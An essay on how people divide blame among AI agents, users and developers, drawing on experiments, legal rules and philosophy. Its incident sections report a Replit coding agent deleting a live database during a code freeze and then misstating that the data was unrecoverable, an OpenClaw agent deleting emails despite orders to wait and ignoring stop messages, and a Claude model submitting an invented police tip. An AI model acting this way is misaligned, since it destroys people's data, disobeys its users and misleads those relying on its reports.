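When people can answer in their own words, they often blame several parties at once. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants discussed situations in which an AI behaved badly towards someone. In every situation, some of them also blamed the user. Many asked why the user had not shut the AI down or switched to another, and one complained that the user "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the programmer, whom they saw as the source of anything the AI might do.

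Together, these results suggest that people blame a human less when the human had less to do with the harm, not simply because they blame the AI more. This fits McManus and colleagues' findings about drivers and soldiers. The safety manager, by contrast, had the same job whatever the machine was called.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

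*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses several of these cases, including Air France flight 447, whose pilots got most of the blame for the crash. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards used to certify it, so only the pilots could count as having failed. The paper warns that a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice could be blamed in the same way if the chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine and the nurse doesn't catch it.

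Cases like these don't show whether ordinary people would blame the human if nobody encouraged them to. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member is always a human employee, and the other is either an AI system or a second human employee, depending on the version. An audit finds the team responsible for a mistake, but the story doesn't show which member made it. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

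| Study | Participants | Mistake | Participant's role | Employee's share, AI teammate | Employee's share, human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The employee | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 (both versions) | Falsified financial information | Observer | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | The employee | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
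| 4 | 601 (both versions) | Discriminatory lending | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | The employee | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The employee got 7 to 13 more points when the teammate was an AI, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. For the falsified information, Nyilasy and colleagues' detailed results give a difference of 13.2 points, which fits the overall effect of 12.15 points in Study 2. Their summary gives 14.2, which seems to be a slip.

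It made no reliable difference whether the team had falsified financial information or mixed up file numbers. Participants assigned themselves eight to ten points less responsibility than they assigned "Jo", the employee they observed in Study 4. They still took more responsibility when their own teammate was an AI, which is surprising because an AI would seem convenient to blame. Even then, participants in Study 1 assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

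### Why the employee got more

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, because it works within limits that others set. That leaves the employee as the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In Study 2, participants also used sliders to divide autonomy between the two members. The employee's share of autonomy was 17.6 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, and each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 more points of responsibility:

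17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3

Perceived autonomy therefore statistically accounts for about 5.3 of the 12.15 points, or 44% of the effect.

Studies 3 and 4 tested two alternative explanations. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they take responsibility for mistakes to prove their value. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel reliably more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people blame the employee because the AI seems to have less of a mind. Participants did rate the AI as having less of a mind, by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

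Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that autonomy matters here and mind perception does not, but the comparison was not quite fair. They measured both autonomy and responsibility with sliders that divided them between the two members. For mind perception, they asked about the teammate alone, on a different kind of scale. Two answers on the same kind of slider tend to be similar, if only because some people leave both near the middle. No study measured autonomy and mind perception together, so the two were never tested against each other. Participants also answered the autonomy questions after assigning responsibility, and may have chosen answers that justified how they had assigned it.

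The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Preregistration makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that gives the desired result. The main result appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of analysis, but the mediation result comes from only one study.

The sliders also make it hard to say whether people blamed the employee more or the AI less. Suppose that on separate scales a participant would give the employee 50 points, a human colleague 50 and an AI 28. The employee's share would be 50% beside the colleague and 64% beside the AI:

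50 / (50 + 28) ≈ 64%

The rise would be about as large as the one in Study 2, but the participant would think no worse of the employee. "AI-induced human responsibility" might mostly reflect a reluctance to hold machines responsible.

Participants also had no way to blame the bank or the company that built the AI. Anyone who thought a human should answer for the AI's mistakes could express that only by moving the slider towards the employee.

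In both Joo's study and Nyilasy and colleagues' study, the people being judged got a smaller share of responsibility when the other party seemed more like a person. Joo compared an AI that seemed to have a mind with a plainer one, and the company got less responsibility beside the first. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human, and the person being judged got more responsibility beside the AI. The results can look contradictory because only the second study compared an AI with a human.

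### What jurors do with the AI's share

A court cannot order an AI to pay compensation, so jurors who blame one have to decide what to do with its share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 American participants who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which somebody loses $100,000.

One of the stories closely resembles the software-bill example. Mr V, who owns an online electronics shop, shares a server with his neighbour Mr U, a restaurant owner. Mr V manages the server but has ignored advice to back up and label the files. Mr U gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds that the server is full and assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter. It deletes them without asking, and most of them belong to Mr V's shop.

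Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, which combines carelessness with the "but for" test and foreseeability. They then divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed the AI. Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story.

Some of these participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

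Participants' views of the AI systems they use in daily life were at most weakly related to how much they blamed the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and either could be due to chance. Joo found a clearer link, but asked about the mind of the particular AI in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. How often this happened depends on how much of the fault the company should have received.

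Three participants show the difference. For another story, in which an AI leaks an author's manuscript, all three had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Benchmark: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Participant P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
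| Participant P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

To get the proportional figures, divide each original share by the 85% that remains without the AI. For the user, this gives:

35 / 0.85 ≈ 41.2

Under one benchmark, the company should take the AI's whole share of the blame, and under the other, everyone's share should grow in proportion. P167 moved the AI's whole share to the company, so no blame leaked. P033 cut the company's share and gave the victim and the user much more, so blame leaked under both benchmarks. P099 kept the old proportions, so some blame leaked under the first benchmark but none under the second.

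Blame leaked in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73%) if the company should have absorbed everything, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if the shares should have grown in proportion. The second total leaves out two participants' answers that gave the AI all the fault, because there were no proportions to preserve. The two percentages come from applying different assumptions to the same people's answers, so the range between them is not a margin of error. Both count the sets of answers that showed leakage and don't measure how much blame moved.

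The choice between the benchmarks is partly moral and legal. If a company answers for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, it should take the AI's whole share. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer liable for the full 64%. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant who can't pay, the proportional benchmark fits better. A California court divided a bankrupt party's portion proportionally, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

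The lower figure is better evidence of a psychological shift, because those participants changed their earlier proportions. But some of them may simply have reconsidered. Participants who had not blamed the AI also divided the fault twice, so their revisions would show how much answers change when people reconsider.

Participants seem to have considered each party's conduct even though they had to divide a fixed total of fault. They had also answered yes-or-no versions of most of the path model's questions about each party. Among pairs of parties that had both caused the harm unintentionally, the party with more of the obligation and capacity to prevent it got at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The path model was less useful for predicting how much fault each party got. When participants gave the same answers about two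 parties, they put their shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

Forcing the shares of blame to add up to 100% is a weakness in a psychology experiment, but many American courts also do this and use the shares to decide who pays. In states that reduce compensation by the victim's share of fault, P033's answer would leave the author with $15,000 less than if the victim's share had stayed at 10%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making a careless company pay everything the victim is owed, even if the jury blames a user who has no money. This would not help a victim to whom the jury had shifted part of the AI's fault.

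### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI that chose to hack a bank more than they blamed its user, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants usually held the employee in a lending story more responsible than the AI. The most likely reason is that the bank-hacking story makes clear that the AI chose to commit the crime, whereas the lending story does not reveal who made the mistake. When participants know only that a human and an AI worked together, they have to guess who was at fault, and they probably assume that the human made the important decisions.

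Meier and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their participants knew which agent had broken a norm, and it no longer mattered whether that agent was human. When a human and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, people know what each did but not which mistake to treat as decisive, and the human again gets more of the blame.

The mock jurors showed a similar pattern. In the story about the server, the AI certainly deleted the files, and 37% of the answers gave it some fault. In another story, a scammer uses one of several fake recordings to convince a man that kidnappers have taken his wife. An AI made one of the recordings and ordinary software made the others, and the police can't tell which one the scammer played. Only 16% of the answers here gave the AI any fault. The two stories differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

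No experiment has varied only whether people know who acted, and the studies that disagree also used different questions. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, while Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider between two teammates. A researcher could test the effect of knowing who acted with the software-bill story. Every participant would read that the owner and the agent both had access to the billing account and that somebody cancelled the wrong service. Half would also see a log showing that the agent cancelled it overnight without asking. Everyone would rate the agent, the owner and the developer on separate scales.

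If uncertainty explains the difference, people who see the log should blame the agent more and the owner less. They would probably still blame the owner somewhat for failing to back up the records, even though the log would show that the owner did not cancel the service.

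## Do people judge real incidents as they judge stories in experiments?

People in experiments learn from the story who chose what, but people judging a real incident have to find that out for themselves. In real life, the owner in the software-bill story would find the customer records gone and have to work out what had happened from a log, a support line and perhaps the agent's own account. The experiments can help predict how people assign blame once they agree on the facts, but people often have to judge real incidents before they agree.

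### What a short story leaves out

An experimenter can tell participants whether the owner approved each cancellation, but newspaper readers often can't find out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers 695 incidents from two public databases and sorts them by how autonomous the agent was. It uses only two levels, low (453 incidents) and high (242), because the reports rarely recorded details such as approval requirements.

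Participants also lose nothing when the records in a story disappear. Someone who has really lost data may be angrier, and Alicke's culpable control model implies that anger leads people to exaggerate how much control the culprit had. But users also remember their own part in what happened, and some will blame themselves more than a stranger would. Others will blame themselves less, as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did when they imagined being the employee.

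In most vignettes, the company says nothing. After a real incident, the developer often makes a statement, and because it usually knows more than anyone else about how the agent works, that statement may supply many of the facts people use to judge what happened. The developer also has legal reasons to be careful, because it may have to pay for a fault it admits, whereas a participant's blame rating in an experiment has no financial consequences for anyone.

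### Stories taken from the news

*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used stories based on seven events reported in the media. One was a beauty contest with an AI judge, which the media portrayed as racist because it chose mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the violation happened and whether participants read about the AI's algorithm.

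Only 43.5% of participants who read about a violation were sure that a moral violation had occurred. Most experiments on blame avoid this doubt by describing acts that are clearly wrong, such as robbing a bank. In the path model, people consider blame only after they notice a harm or a broken rule, so many observers of a real AI failure may never ask who was at fault.

The violation made participants judge the AI's conduct as more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmer or the users. They also saw the AI as moderately aware, intentional and responsible. Lima and colleagues later found almost the opposite when they studied discrimination, which greatly increased blame for the developer but hardly increased it for the AI. This is possibly because their participants read the AI's stated reason for rejecting a woman, which suggests a fault in how somebody built it. Participants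 who read about the contest might have seen only a suspicious set of winners. The studies also asked different questions, one about wrongness and the other about blame.

Information about the algorithm made participants more likely to report a violation. It also made the AI seem to have slightly more of a mind, though this effect was marginal. Explaining how an AI works therefore doesn't always lead people to see it as a mere mechanism.

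The events were real, but the participants were still reading researchers' short accounts of other people's losses. The reactions of people involved in an incident are harder to interpret. The three incidents below differ in who had control, but also in almost everything else.

### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

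Lemkin had set the goal and forbidden the action that did the damage. But the freeze can't have been a technical barrier, because the agent could still change the live database. Replit could have removed that ability. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin could have kept valuable data away from an agent he was only testing, but Replit was in the best position to prevent the deletion.

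Lemkin posted that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze", as quoted by The Stack. Replit is the name of both the company and its product, so the post doesn't show which he blamed. He also wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked how anyone could rely on it if it "ignores all orders". Ordinary tools can't disobey, but Lemkin evidently saw no conflict between calling the agent a tool and accusing it of disobedience. An experiment that made him choose one description would have missed that he held both views.

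Masad wrote that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", called this unacceptable, and said it "should never be possible". He first described the deletion as something the agent did, then treated it as a flaw in the company's product. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV.

The agent also produced a confession, in which it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked. This is weak evidence of a guilty conscience, because the agent had also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it. Its explanation of its own motives deserves no more trust than its statements about the database. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what it said about the data. He was accepting some fault for believing the agent, though not for the deletion.

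Some observers were harder on Lemkin. The Stack wrote that he had "wailed" on social media and filed its article under the words "vibe coding CEO deletes production database". Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI. This wording attributes the deletion to a human. That seems unfair to Lemkin, who had ordered the agent to change nothing, unless he was wrong to give an experimental agent access to live data at all.

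### An agent that had orders to wait

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost emails in February 2026 when an AI agent acted without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

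*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she said its size had made the software condense the earlier part of the conversation and lose her instruction. She sent the agent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

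The reports differ on how many emails Yue lost. Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the number in the hundreds. Yue's screenshot includes a command to delete everything older than 15 February except emails on a keep list, so "entire" may be an exaggeration.

Yue thought her agent would ask before acting, but partway through the job it started behaving like the agent in the one-instruction version. Experiments on supervised and autonomous machines don't cover this situation, because participants were told which kind of machine they were judging. An owner who reasonably believes the agent will ask has an excuse that the owner in the one-instruction version lacks.

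Several other parties had some control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, distinguishes the owner from the company that supplies the language model. The company influences the agent through training, and the owner through written instructions, permissions and settings. OpenClaw's developers decided how it condenses long conversations. The software prompts the agent to save important information first, which shows that the developers had foreseen that something might get lost.

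OpenClaw also loads certain instruction files every time the model runs. If Yue had put her rule in one of them, it would probably have survived. An ordinary user might not know this, but people expect more from a specialist.

Someone on X asked Yue, "were you intentionally testing its guardrails or did you make a rookie mistake?" Both possibilities put the responsibility on her. She replied that it was a rookie mistake. A writer for PC Gamer agreed, and said this was not the kind of mistake one wants from a director of AI safety. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* criticised the software's lack of safeguards.

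Like Replit's agent, Yue's agent apologised. It acknowledged breaking her rule, told her she was right to be upset and promised it would not happen again. Yue had little reason to rely on that promise, since the software might lose it as it had lost her instruction.

### A false tip to the police

In the third incident, only the developer was using the agent. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test of its model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was a Philadelphia police request for information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model submitted an invented tip.

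Anthropic was both the developer and the user. It set a very broad goal, chance determined which page the model landed on, and the model chose what to do there. The incident therefore falls somewhere between two versions of the software-bill story, the one in which the agent gets a single instruction and the one in which it sets its own goal.

Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. According to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". People could reasonably disagree about whether a false murder tip is destructive. The title of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the impression that the agent disobeyed, and people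 who consider the tip destructive will see it that way. Others will see a developer that left a gap in its instructions.

The model's intent is also unclear. The tip described a memory of seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. The model presumably submitted the form on purpose, since its job was to carry out tasks on the page, but it may have been filling in the form with sample text rather than trying to mislead detectives. Participants could learn from the story whether George, the factory robot, had acted intentionally, but nobody can look this up for Claude.

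The tip did little harm. The police found that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. But Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days later, when it examined its test logs. It told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and demanded that technology companies prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

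The model had no part in the delay, so this criticism was aimed at the company. But in the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, the police called the AI's "rogue behavior" unacceptable. A reader who saw only the headline would think the police had condemned the agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a form "when it should not have". "Unintended" in the title refers to the company's intentions, not Claude's. Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal impact. It responded through developer control, by changing its training and switching off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

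| | Replit's agent | Yue's OpenClaw agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Lemkin | Yue | Anthropic in outline, the model in detail |
| What had the user forbidden? | Any change without approval | Any action without approval | Destructive submissions, among other things, but not all forms |
| Who could have stopped it? | Nobody, once it had begun | Yue, but only at her computer | Apparently nobody, since no one was watching |
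| Whom did the person or organisation affected blame? | Lemkin blamed Replit, the agent or the company or both | Yue blamed herself | The police blamed Anthropic |

### How well the experiments predict these reactions

Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people will heavily blame an AI that chooses a harmful action itself, and will also blame a developer who tested it too little. Lemkin's reaction fits this fairly well. He condemned the agent's disobedience but did not excuse the company, saying he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

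The police statement fits only the prediction about the developer, because the police didn't criticize Claude separately from Anthropic. One reason may be that people often use public blame to get something. The police could demand better precautions from Anthropic, and Lemkin could get a refund from Replit, but neither could get anything useful from an AI. Participants in an experiment can give an AI 70 points of blame without wanting anything from it. Philadelphia's detectives might have blamed Claude too if a researcher had given them the same scale.

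Yue's reaction is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. Her agent ignored repeated orders, yet she called the incident her own mistake. Firefighters in an earlier study took disobedience as a sign of autonomy in a robot. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants, however, also took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. But Yue was answering a question about her own conduct in front of a large audience, and the lost emails were hers. If the agent had deleted somebody else's emails, that person might have blamed her, the software or both.

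Commentators can also influence whom people blame by choosing which question to ask. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that reviewers of such incidents in effect ask who gave the agent too much authority. That question will probably lead people to blame the user. Huang would instead ask what the user actually authorised. People authorise a task in ordinary language, while the software permits individual operations. A user could approve 47 individually reasonable steps without approving the harm they cause together.

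These public statements come from a few people and organisations, most of them with an audience, and journalists chose which replies to quote, so they are not a sample of public opinion. Yue's story probably spread partly because it is funny that an AI safety specialist had to run across the house to stop an AI. The incidents are not typical either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* warns that incident databases show which failures people documented, not how often failures happen. The statements can show that people sometimes blame an agent and its maker together, but not how common this is.

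A survey could get closer to public opinion. Soon after an incident, researchers could ask a representative sample of the public who was to blame, randomly varying which true facts each participant reads first. For the Philadelphia tip, some participants could first read that Anthropic had forbidden destructive submissions, and others that its instructions had not ruled out forms. Participants still wouldn't have lost anything in the incident, but the survey would show how much their judgments depend on which fact a reporter puts first.

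### Who benefits from calling it autonomous?

People involved in an incident also have something to gain from how they describe the agent. For a user such as Lemkin, saying that the agent "goes rogue" makes his own precautions look adequate. Calling it a tool helps him too, because people who buy a faulty tool expect the manufacturer to fix the problem.

Developers have mixed interests in how autonomous their products seem. Fortune noted in an article on Replit that companies increasingly present their coding products as autonomous agents. But after a failure, these companies would rather not suggest that their products are uncontrollable. Masad instead described a design flaw that engineers were already fixing, which was commercially much safer. His description may also have been accurate, since separating the databases would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

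Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. Publishing its own model's misbehaviour supports that reputation, and so does the judgment that the impact was minimal. Saying that Claude submitted the form could make the company seem less directly involved, although the remedies make clear that the company was in charge of the test. The police needed the public to trust their tip line. They also had reason to emphasise the company's failure to notice the tip, because they hadn't noticed it either.

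Yue had less to gain from either description. She gave a technical explanation and admitted a mistake, when she could have blamed a disobedient agent, which would also have been good publicity for AI safety research. This makes her account more credible, though admitting a mistake quickly can also be the best way to end an embarrassing conversation.

News outlets also benefit from presenting an agent as autonomous, because "rogue" makes a better headline than "inadequately restricted". Readers may then form an impression of the agent's independence before they learn anything about its permissions.

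### Contracts that ignore autonomy

Before people use a company's agent, they accept terms of service that assign much of the responsibility. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 such documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use. The companies generally give users any rights the companies have in the code that the AI produces, and make users responsible for checking the code and for what happens when they use it.

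Users bear this responsibility "regardless of how much autonomous action the agent took". The contracts treat whatever the agent does as an extension of what the user wanted. Anthropic's terms explicitly cover actions such as manipulating software, which customers use at their own risk, and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid. Replit requires users to compensate it for losses from their use of its platform. The Replit terms that Treude examined date from August 2025, a few weeks after Masad publicly called the deletion of Lemkin's data unacceptable.

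Ordinary people make distinctions that are missing from these contracts. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user much less when he hadn't ordered the bank hack, and they still blamed a careless developer. Under terms like these, the owner in the software-bill story would be equally responsible whether they had approved the cancellation or gone home.

One of OpenAI's contract clauses comes closer to everyday judgment. It promises some business customers protection against certain claims over the AI's output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. How the customer used the available controls therefore matters, just as the choice of settings matters to people who blame a self-driving car's owner for it.

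The contrast with lay judgment is smaller than it looks, because contracts and blame have different purposes. A contract determines who bears a loss, and a customer can accept that risk and still think the developer behaved badly. A company can also do more than its contract requires, such as by offering a refund to an angry customer with a large following. Terms of service also generally bind only the people who accept them, and neither the customers whose records the firm lost nor the Philadelphia police agreed to the agent's terms.

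Treude argues that the contracts suit an assistant whose user checks each suggestion, but fit less well when agents carry out long tasks alone. The contracts depend on users being able to verify the work, which becomes harder as the agent does more of it. Treude suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use.

Colorado has taken a different approach from the contracts, with a 2026 rule on dividing fault between developers and deployers. The rule is closer to lay judgment in one way, since people also blame the organisation that builds an AI and the one that uses it for different things. It is further from lay judgment in another, because an AI agent is neither a developer nor a deployer and so gets no share of the fault, whereas some of the mock jurors described earlier gave an AI part of it. Under the rule, anyone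 who blamed the agent for the lost customer records would have to reassign its share, perhaps to the developer that programmed it or to the firm that left it unwatched.

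## Are people right to let autonomy govern blame?

Some mock jurors assigned an AI part of the fault for deleting a shopkeeper's orders. An experiment can show how often people do this, but not whether the AI deserved the blame. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and finds that human-like behaviour is one of the things that lead people to see machines as moral agents. But a human-like manner doesn't help an agent notice customer records, so it is a poor reason to blame the agent for losing them. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy is a better reason.

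### Independence and responsibility

A fox that kills a farmer's hens acts without anyone's control, but it doesn't deserve blame, because it cannot understand why it shouldn't kill them. Independence is therefore not enough for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that philosophers usually require more for moral responsibility than what engineers call autonomy, such as the capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. The agent in the one-instruction version of the software-bill story may be autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

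Responsibility seems to require independence in the sense of control over one's own conduct, but not in the sense of freedom from supervision. A puppet has no such control, so nobody blames it. But a trainee accountant whose manager approves every payment is still at fault for recommending one without reading the invoice, because the manager limits what the trainee can do alone, not how carefully the trainee works. If an AI agent can deserve blame at all, then an agent that asks for approval before acting deserves some when it calls a service "unused" without checking.

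### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and users of an ordinary product have both because they can learn from the operating manual what the product will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because the user had no reason to expect that.

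Learning machines don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had been changing its own settings since it was installed. Such machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are a normal part of how they work. Neural networks also store what they learn in large sets of numbers that nobody can simply read.

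Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about war, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender:

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for the deaths that occur.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither control nor predict, unless they were negligent.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target.
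4. The weapon is not responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves.

Much of this argument could apply to the lost customer records. The developer did not choose which service to cancel, the owner had gone home, and the agent presumably cannot suffer. But the conclusion that people shouldn't use such machines depends on the special demands of a just war, and most people accept that some everyday losses are nobody's fault.

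### Who took the risk?

According to Stuart and Kneer, the philosopher Leveringhaus replies that users are responsible for what an AI causes if they knowingly ran the risk. On this view, an owner who knows that an agent might cancel something valuable, and lets it work overnight anyway, is responsible for the result. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for autonomous weapons.

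This disagreement is partly about how much a person has to foresee. Matthias argues that statistics on how well most elevators perform don't determine who is responsible when one fails. Leveringhaus replies that the user only has to have known about the risk. Everyday judgment seems closer to Leveringhaus. Somebody who lets off fireworks in a dry forest can't predict which tree will catch fire, but is still to blame for the fire.

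For someone to deserve blame, though, the risk they knew about must also be unreasonable. Every driver knows that driving can kill people, but a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van may deserve no blame. Letting an agent cancel services overnight is fairly reasonable if the firm has backups, but reckless if one of those services holds the only copy of the firm's customer data.

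Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even for humans. If a delivery firm hires a driver without checking for a licence, and the driver speeds and runs somebody over, the driver's free choice does not clear the firm of responsibility. Sparrow could answer that the firm is responsible for the hiring but not for the speeding. Matthias similarly separates a manufacturer's failure to warn buyers about its elevators from what a particular elevator does.

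This distinction makes the gap much less alarming, though it still exists. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the agent's choice of service, but the owner can still answer for leaving the agent unsupervised, and the developer for letting it cancel services without seeing what they held. If both took reasonable care, the loss resembles an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that such accidents happen with older machines. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

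Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases more common, which is a reasonable worry. But a developer who knows its agent is unpredictable has a reason to limit what the agent can do, so unpredictability is only a partial excuse.

### Punishing the machine

Another way to close the gap is to hold the machine itself responsible. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that something can be responsible even if it cannot feel pain. It proposes robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents a wrong choice and its seriousness, and that makes the robot revise how it judges similar situations. Such a robot would have good moral judgment only within its own job, just as a program that plays Go expertly may be useless at chess.

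The Gradient essay also discusses John Danaher's worry that people who want to punish someone for a serious harm, but find it unsatisfying to punish a robot, may look for a human scapegoat. In response, the essay suggests that people may be quite willing to punish robots. In one experiment, the robot Robovie wrongly insisted that players had found too few objects to win a game. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. This is evidence that people would find it satisfying to punish a robot, but not that the robot would deserve it.

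Machine guilt requires an agent to behave differently after it does harm. Replit's agent apologized after deleting a database, but it would also have to change how it works, for example by checking what a database contains before changing anything. Even then, correcting the agent seems closer to repair than to punishment. Sparrow observes that people who punish someone and later learn that the person was innocent feel they have done a serious wrong. An owner who needlessly corrects an agent has probably only wasted some time.

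### The argument from design

Hakli and Mäkelä see a weakness in the usual arguments that robots can't be morally responsible. When a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, engineers reply that they will build it into the next model. So Hakli and Mäkelä assume, for the sake of argument, that robots have every capacity moral agency requires, including consciousness and emotions, and ask how the robots got those capacities.

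They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Afterwards Beth works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life on reflection. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as their present abilities.

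Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that something else imposed on it and that it cannot get rid of.
2. A robot needs a built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, because without one it has no motive to do anything, even learn.
3. Its designers impose this objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it.
4. This undermines the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from the objective.

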